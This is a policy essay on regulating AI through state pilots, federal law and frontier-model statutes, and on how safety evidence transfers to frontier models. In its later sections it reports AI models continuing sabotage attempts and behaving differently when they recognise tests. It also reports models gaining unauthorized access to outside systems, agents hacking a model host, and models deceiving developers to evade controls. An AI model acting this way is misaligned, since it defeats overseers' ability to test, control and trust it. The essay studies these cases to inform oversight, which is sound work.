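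Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, concludes that the pilot meets the FDA's definition of a device. Public Citizen quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article with a similar view. In *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions*, former FDA chief counsel Lowell Schiller argues instead that software that renews prescriptions is in effect practicing medicine, which states regulate, and that the FDA could choose not to act even if it has authority.

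Schiller is probably right that the FDA can choose not to act, but the first argument doesn't settle who has authority. A state can decide who may perform surgery while the FDA regulates the surgeon's instruments. Authority over AI is harder to divide this way because the product does the professional's job. Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over such products, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

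The FDA has neither approved nor stopped Utah's experiment. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the agency had not commented publicly on the pilot. In July a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the FDA had not authorized any AI chatbots and was committed to innovation and safety. Other states should not treat this restraint as permission, because a later administration could enforce the device rules against a service that thousands of patients relied on.

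In August the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposed judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how serious an error would be. Autonomous renewal of a blood thinner would rank high on both. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say which functions count as devices, and that formal guidance could be years away. The agency also declines to say, on the web page for its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, whether its existing legal powers would cover the approaches it discusses.

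One of the FDA's questions was whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored the product closely afterwards. If the answer is yes, the monitoring that Utah requires could become a model for federal rules, and the gaps in that monitoring would matter far beyond Utah.

Congress could resolve the conflict by passing the Healthy Technology Act, a House bill from January 2025 that would let an AI prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA had authorized it. That requirement is stricter than Utah's current arrangement, which has only the state's permission.

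### What the FDA would accept from a pilot

*Real-world evidence* is clinical evidence from data collected during ordinary care, such as health records, insurance claims and patients' own reports. The FDA accepts it for device decisions if the data are relevant to the question and reliable. It must meet the same standard as other evidence the agency relies on, which is "valid scientific evidence".

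Doctronic's published results would be weak evidence under this test because they measure agreement with physicians rather than patients' health. Data linked to hospital records would be stronger evidence.

Privacy is less of an obstacle than it was. Orrick's *FDA Removes Significant Barrier to Using Real-World Evidence in Product Submissions* (2025) reports that the FDA no longer always requires identifiable records for individual patients in device applications and instead decides case by case. Researchers could link pilot and hospital records inside a secure state system and then remove the names.

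If the software in Utah's pilot is a device, the FDA could decide that the pilot needed an *investigational device exemption*, which is federal permission to use an unapproved device in a study. Clinical tests of a device often need one. Collecting data about a legally marketed device during normal care usually doesn't, but no AI chatbot has FDA authorization, and Utah's pilot itself changes how patients get their drugs. Companies can ask the FDA about a study plan in advance, and a second state should require them to do so before it signs an agreement.

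### Federal rules for driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates defects and oversees recalls. It can therefore act on problems that first appear in one state, as it did with the behavior of Waymo's cars around school buses, without deciding beforehand whether the software drives well.

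A vehicle needs federal permission if it departs from federal standards, for example because it has no steering wheel. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 such vehicles a year per manufacturer. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which a House subcommittee approved in February, would raise the limit to 90,000, require a safety case and bar states from regulating how automated driving systems perform. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

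The safety case would improve on certification alone. But a broad ban on state performance rules could end requirements like California's test miles, and perhaps restrictions like the one that took Waymo off the freeways. Congress could avoid this by setting national vehicle standards and explicitly letting states collect data and restrict where the vehicles drive.

### Federal sandboxes and overriding state laws

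Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. The agency responsible for a rule would review each request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal.

Such a program could fill a gap, because Utah cannot waive the FDA's requirements. Its design is weaker than Utah's in two ways. Ten years is long enough for a test to become a permanent service without anyone deciding that it should, and the power to overrule the agency would give officials with less medical knowledge the final say on a medical product.

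Other proposals would stop states from making their own AI rules. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened some states' federal funding. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that states keep their authority over medical practice but that Utah's conditions could attract scrutiny if federal standards become more uniform. Polsinelli, however, suggests that the pilot programs in Utah and Texas may satisfy the administration's demand for "minimally burdensome" oversight.

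Polsinelli is probably right about the programs themselves, since they relax rules, but a broad federal override could still undermine them indirectly. Doctronic agrees to monthly reports and physician review because prescribing without a license would otherwise be illegal. If Congress overrode the state law that reserves prescribing for people, the company would have no reason to sign an agreement, and Utah could no longer demand evidence from it.

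In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to create regulatory sandboxes and to override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome, with exceptions for areas such as child protection. The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that combined an override with new duties for AI companies. Neither a general override nor the SANDBOX Act appears to have become law before the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress.

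Bills that do not pass by early January 2027 expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A bill that overrides state laws without adding federal safeguards now looks unlikely to pass, while President Trump could veto one that adds strong safeguards without an override. A compromise would have to include some of both, and states that want to keep running pilots should ask for an explicit exception to the override. The executive order doesn't depend on Congress, so the threat of lawsuits remains.

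### Many state trials or one national test

The best argument for many trials is that they show how much results depend on local conditions. Suppose the AI's error rate in a typical state differs from the national average by about 1 percentage point. Even a very large trial in one randomly chosen state would miss the national average by about that much. The average of *k* randomly chosen states would miss it by roughly 1/√*k* points, or about 0.3 points for ten states. Separate trials also limit the harm from a bad system or a bad measure. If a national regulator had adopted California's disengagement counts, for example, every state might have spent a decade collecting them.

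Bressman makes a good case that AI needs national standards because companies now define their own benchmarks and promise to study performance after launch. Bressman compares this to American medical schools, which varied widely in quality in the early 20th century. A critical survey in 1910 led to common requirements. States still license doctors, but they rely on national bodies to accredit schools and set examinations.

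A national test could also measure rare harms much sooner. Ten states, each matching Doctronic's recent pace in Utah, could rule out a rate of one dangerous renewal in 10,000 in less than four years, while Utah alone would need 37. The states would have to use the same software and count the same things.

The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about where testing happens and the second is about who sets the rules. Running trials in several contrasting states under a common protocol would have most of the advantages of both. Getting states to agree on the protocol would be difficult. If they can't, a single national trial with randomly chosen sites would be better.

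### Making pilots comparable

The European Union is trying something similar. Its AI Act requires every member state to establish at least one AI sandbox, with a deadline that is now August 2027, and requires the EU's AI Office to collect combined findings. In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) explain that combining findings will be hard because testing tools produce results in different formats, and measures and thresholds vary between sectors. They propose software that converts the results into a shared format and keeps a tamper-evident log. An early version contributed to an official report on one sandbox test, but the pilot did not test many of the software's features.

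Results reported in a shared format still aren't comparable if the measures are defined differently. Doctronic's two agreement rates, 91 and 97 percent, could appear in the same column even though they use different definitions of agreement. American states should therefore first agree on what counts as a renewal, an unsafe renewal, an escalation and an adverse event, and on when the time allowed for reporting begins. A common protocol would also specify how physicians select and judge cases, and require every company to report the software version and the number of people who left early.

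States can pool results without sharing patients' records by each running the same analysis on their own computers and releasing only the totals for each group of patients. The combined report should show every state's result separately. If nine states have an unsafe-renewal rate of 1 percent and the tenth has 6 percent, the average of 1.5 percent would hide the tenth state's much higher rate.

*Mutual recognition*, in which one state accepts another's tests, would spare companies much repetition. It suits some kinds of evidence better than others:

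| Evidence from the first state | What a second state should do |
|---|---|
| Simulated hard stops | Accept it for the same software version and the same rules |
| Identity checks and label reading | Accept it after a brief local check |
| Unsafe renewals, judged from full charts | Use it to plan a smaller local test |
| Days without medication avoided | Measure it again, because ordinary care differs |

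Recognizing one state's results elsewhere also gives companies more reason to look for the easiest regulator. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage" if national authorities interpret the AI Act differently, and wants the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to coordinate the authorities. European companies gain relatively little from shopping around, because the sandboxes cannot relax the law and taking part does not create a presumption of compliance. American companies can gain much more, because a sandbox like Utah's makes an otherwise illegal service legal. Doctronic chose Utah partly because its officials were friendly to technology.

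If every state accepted every other state's results, a company would need to satisfy only the least demanding state. States should therefore recognize only pilots that meet the common protocol and whose results an independent evaluator has checked. When one state suspends a company, it should send the others its evidence at once, and they should decide within days whether to restrict the same software. Arizona did the opposite when it welcomed Uber in 2016.

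## Using pilot evidence in policy for the most capable AI models

Doctronic's software renews prescriptions and Waymo's cars drive, but a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can do much of the work that people do at a computer. Its developer does not know in advance what users will ask of it. State findings about the safety of a particular system are weak evidence about frontier models. Lawmakers who want to regulate these models could learn more from the states' experience with rules such as staged permission, incident reports and outside audits, although states have tried only some of the rules that matter.

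### Why safety findings transfer poorly

Utah can write a testable claim about Doctronic because the software has one job and a fixed list of drugs. A frontier model is not limited to one job, and the same model may draft a letter, plan a chemistry experiment and work alone for hours on a computer program. An error rate averaged over all three tasks would not show how reliable the model is at any one of them. There is also no obvious profession to compare it with, since none does the same mix of work.

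A state cannot contain the effects of a pilot that uses one of the most capable AI models. California can keep Waymo off its freeways, but a developer that puts a model online usually offers it in every state on the same day. Even if Ohio limited a trial to 500 of its own residents, one of them could use the model to attack a hospital's computers in Oregon.

Some possible harms are too large for any trial. Illinois's new law on frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's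 control. If 250 clean prescription renewals cannot rule out one dangerous renewal in 10,000, no pilot will rule out an event that might happen once in a billion uses. A prescribing pilot can also stop after its first serious injury and still protect most patients, but stopping after the first catastrophe would be far too late.

New versions of a model also behave differently from old ones. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether several of Anthropic's models would continue an attempt at sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6 actively continued in 3 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 7 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. A rule based on any one of these results would have been wrong about the other two models. Doctronic could rerun a fixed set of past renewals after each update, but nobody has a comparable set covering everything a frontier model can do.

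Finally, a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. Evaluators usually have to study dangerous behavior in simulations, because it would be reckless to wait for it to happen in real use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's October report on an incident in its own testing, found that models can wrongly conclude that real people are simulated and act against them. A model that thinks it is in a test might behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it believes nothing is at stake.

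Better test results from newer models are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they knew they were being evaluated. The difference matters because tests can miss a fault in a model that recognizes them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real situations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 tests, only the 100 or so that it doesn't recognize could reveal the fault, and there is about a 37 percent chance that none of them would.

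A renewal pilot has less of this problem because most of its cases involve real patients. The problem could still arise if the AI's instructions revealed whether a physician would check its work, so the company should use the same instructions in every phase.

### What a narrow product can show about a general model

Many narrow products run on a general model that another company built. A pilot of such a product tests the model together with its instructions, the databases it can search, the hard stops, and the people who use and supervise it. The results are good evidence about that combination in that use, but much weaker evidence about the model alone.

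A pilot's findings about human reviewers may be the easiest to reuse, because people's habits do not change with each software release. Automation complacency can affect an engineer who approves an AI's changes to a program as easily as a physician who approves an AI's prescription renewals. If Utah measured how quickly its reviewers' attention declined, AI developers could use the result to design checks on their own staff. They would still have to run those checks, since engineers may tire faster or slower than physicians.

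To learn anything about the model itself, the company has to record what the model did separately from what the rest of the product did. If a service never renews a controlled substance, the model may have refused every such request, or ordinary code may have blocked the requests before the model received them. The log would need at least the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
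| Exact version of the general model, and the date of each change | A supplier can alter a model without changing its name |
| Full instructions to the model | The same model can behave well under one set and badly under another |
| Tools and data it could use | A model that cannot send prescriptions cannot send a wrong one |
| The model's proposal before any filter or person changed it | Separates the model's mistakes from those the safeguards caught |
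| What the filter or person then did | Shows how much the result depends on the safeguards |

If several products use the same version of a model and keep such logs, comparing the logs could reveal a fault in the model. For example, if a renewal service, a tutoring app and a legal helpline all find that the model gives in when a user insists, the cause is probably the model, and its developer should hear about it. But the logs would cover only the kinds of behavior these products allow. Nobody asks a renewal service to break into a computer network, so even 100,000 correct renewals would be almost no evidence about whether the model would help someone do it.

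### Why experience with rules transfers better

Rules work through the incentives of companies and officials, which differ much less between industries than the technology does. California's disengagement reports failed partly because companies decided which takeovers counted. Cruise's crash reports left out the most important fact. Frontier AI developers have similar reasons to classify incidents as minor or describe them selectively, so a rule that led robotaxi companies to do this will probably lead AI developers to do it too.

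Staged permission is the hardest of these rules to transfer. A driverless car endangers the public only once it is on a public road, so a permit to enter the road comes in time. A frontier model can be dangerous before release, while its developer's own staff use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of mid-July, examines *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It treats catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. If that is right, a permit required only before public release would come after the more dangerous stage. The first permit would have to be required before the model got broad access to the developer's systems.

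Withdrawing permission is also harder for some models. California could bar Waymo from its freeways in November because Waymo controls every car. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it just as quickly. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have a copy, and no regulator can recall every copy.

### Three state laws on frontier models

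California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier models. None requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. The laws therefore test public disclosure, incident reporting and, in Illinois, outside audits, but not staged permission.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits in 2028 |
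| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Same | Same |
| Strictest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The laws have two tiers. In New York, according to Davis Polk, every frontier developer must publish reports about its models and report critical safety incidents, while large developers must also publish and follow a risk management framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way.

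New York also came close to requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a version of the law that included an annual independent audit. The final version has no such requirement and brought the law closer to California's. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

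These laws have produced little evidence so far, and only California's is in force. Anyone can read the frameworks that companies have published under it, but incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. Illinois's first summary is due in 2029. Congress may have overridden all three laws by then.

Even with more data, comparing the states would provide limited evidence, because the same few large developers fall under all three laws. A company that has to meet a 72-hour deadline in New York gains little from having 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result "a de facto national compliance standard". This leaves no group of similar companies under a different rule to use for comparison.

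The overlap does allow one useful comparison. From January, a developer may have to report the same incident to New York within three days and to California within 15 days. If the later report often corrects the earlier one, the short deadline makes reports less accurate, and lawmakers could ask for a brief notice first and a full account later. If the reports leave out different things, the agencies can compare what they were told, as two of them did over the Cruise crash. Illinois could also compare each developer's record before and after audits begin, though with so few developers this would produce a set of case studies.

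The definition of a *critical safety incident* is a bigger problem. In Illinois it covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights or by loss of control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit such deception and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's definition is nearly identical. A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not qualify, so incident reports under these laws would include almost nothing about near misses.

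The fines are also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. The laws' effect will therefore depend mostly on whether hidden incidents are discovered, how much developers care about their reputations and how well whistleblowers are protected.

Illinois's audits should help with discovery. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check whether companies comply with "their own standards". A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with specific commitments.

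### Outside checks when counting is not enough

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how hard they are even to count. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, records of what Anthropic's models did in tests, that found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI risks. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

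The wider search is much better evidence than the first one, though the company used one of its own models to assess the conduct of others. Even a complete count would cover only past events. If no model has caused a catastrophe, the reason may be that the models have no harmful tendencies, that safeguards would stop them, or that they are not yet capable enough. Any of these would explain a count of zero, but only the first two give much reassurance about a more capable model.

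A safety case, which California now requires for driverless cars, can separate these explanations because it breaks the conclusion into claims that a reviewer can test one by one. Anthropic's risk report has this form. Its claims include that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. One supporting claim rests on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which is similar to the evidence a pilot produces. The report also gives a reason to doubt that evidence, which is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

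In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

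A safety case that identifies what its verdict depends on is more useful to a regulator than a verdict of "low risk" alone. If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do much harm, the case no longer holds when they become more capable, however good their record. A regulator's rule could require a new safety case when a model passes a stated level of capability, instead of waiting for an incident or an annual review.

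Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. After the review, in mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, with no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

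Giving evaluators more access did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive private data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let the evaluators publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. A state agency could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted evidence in confidence and checking that it supports the conclusions.

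Outside reviewers are still worth having because they do disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An agreement on thresholds needs to specify who decides whether a model has crossed one, as Utah's stage gates do.

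Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the voluntary promises that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made to the administration. By December 31, 2026, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The promises set no deadline for the auditors' work, so a company could hire an auditor on time and have no findings a year later. If the auditors do publish, they could show how much access such work needs and how long it takes, a year before Illinois's requirement begins.

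### Workable rules and false confidence

State experience is arguably the best available guide to workable rules. California needed years of filings to see what was wrong with disengagement reports, and Utah tightened its reporting rule for its later pilots. Lawmakers who ignored this record would have to guess which definitions companies can stretch and which deadlines they can meet. No other U.S. source offers comparable experience with binding rules for autonomous AI.

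But a workable rule may still offer little protection. Even if every developer meets the 72-hour deadline for five years, lawmakers will not know whether a report within 72 hours would help anyone contain a model that had escaped its developer's control.

The opposing worry is that success with mild risks will make officials too confident about severe ones. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. Benton was about to join METR and so had some stake in the case for outside scrutiny, but the point about luck is hard to dismiss, because a few years without a severe incident would be expected from safe models and also from dangerous ones that have not yet faced the conditions that would lead them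 to cause harm.

A low rate of mild failures in a pilot is stronger evidence about severe failures when the two have the same causes. For cars they often do, so Waymo's low rate of serious injuries is some evidence about its rate of deaths. A chatbot getting a date wrong has little in common with it helping someone make a biological weapon, so fewer wrong dates would not be evidence that it is less likely to help with a weapon. Other mild failures are more closely related to severe ones. If a model ignores a limit on a trivial task or hides what it has done, the same behavior could be disastrous in a model with more power.

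States could ask for these cases. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and by how deceptive it was. A law could use the same two scales and require developers to report every case above a set level, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would also have to report how many transcripts they searched and by what method, because otherwise a company could appear safer by searching less.
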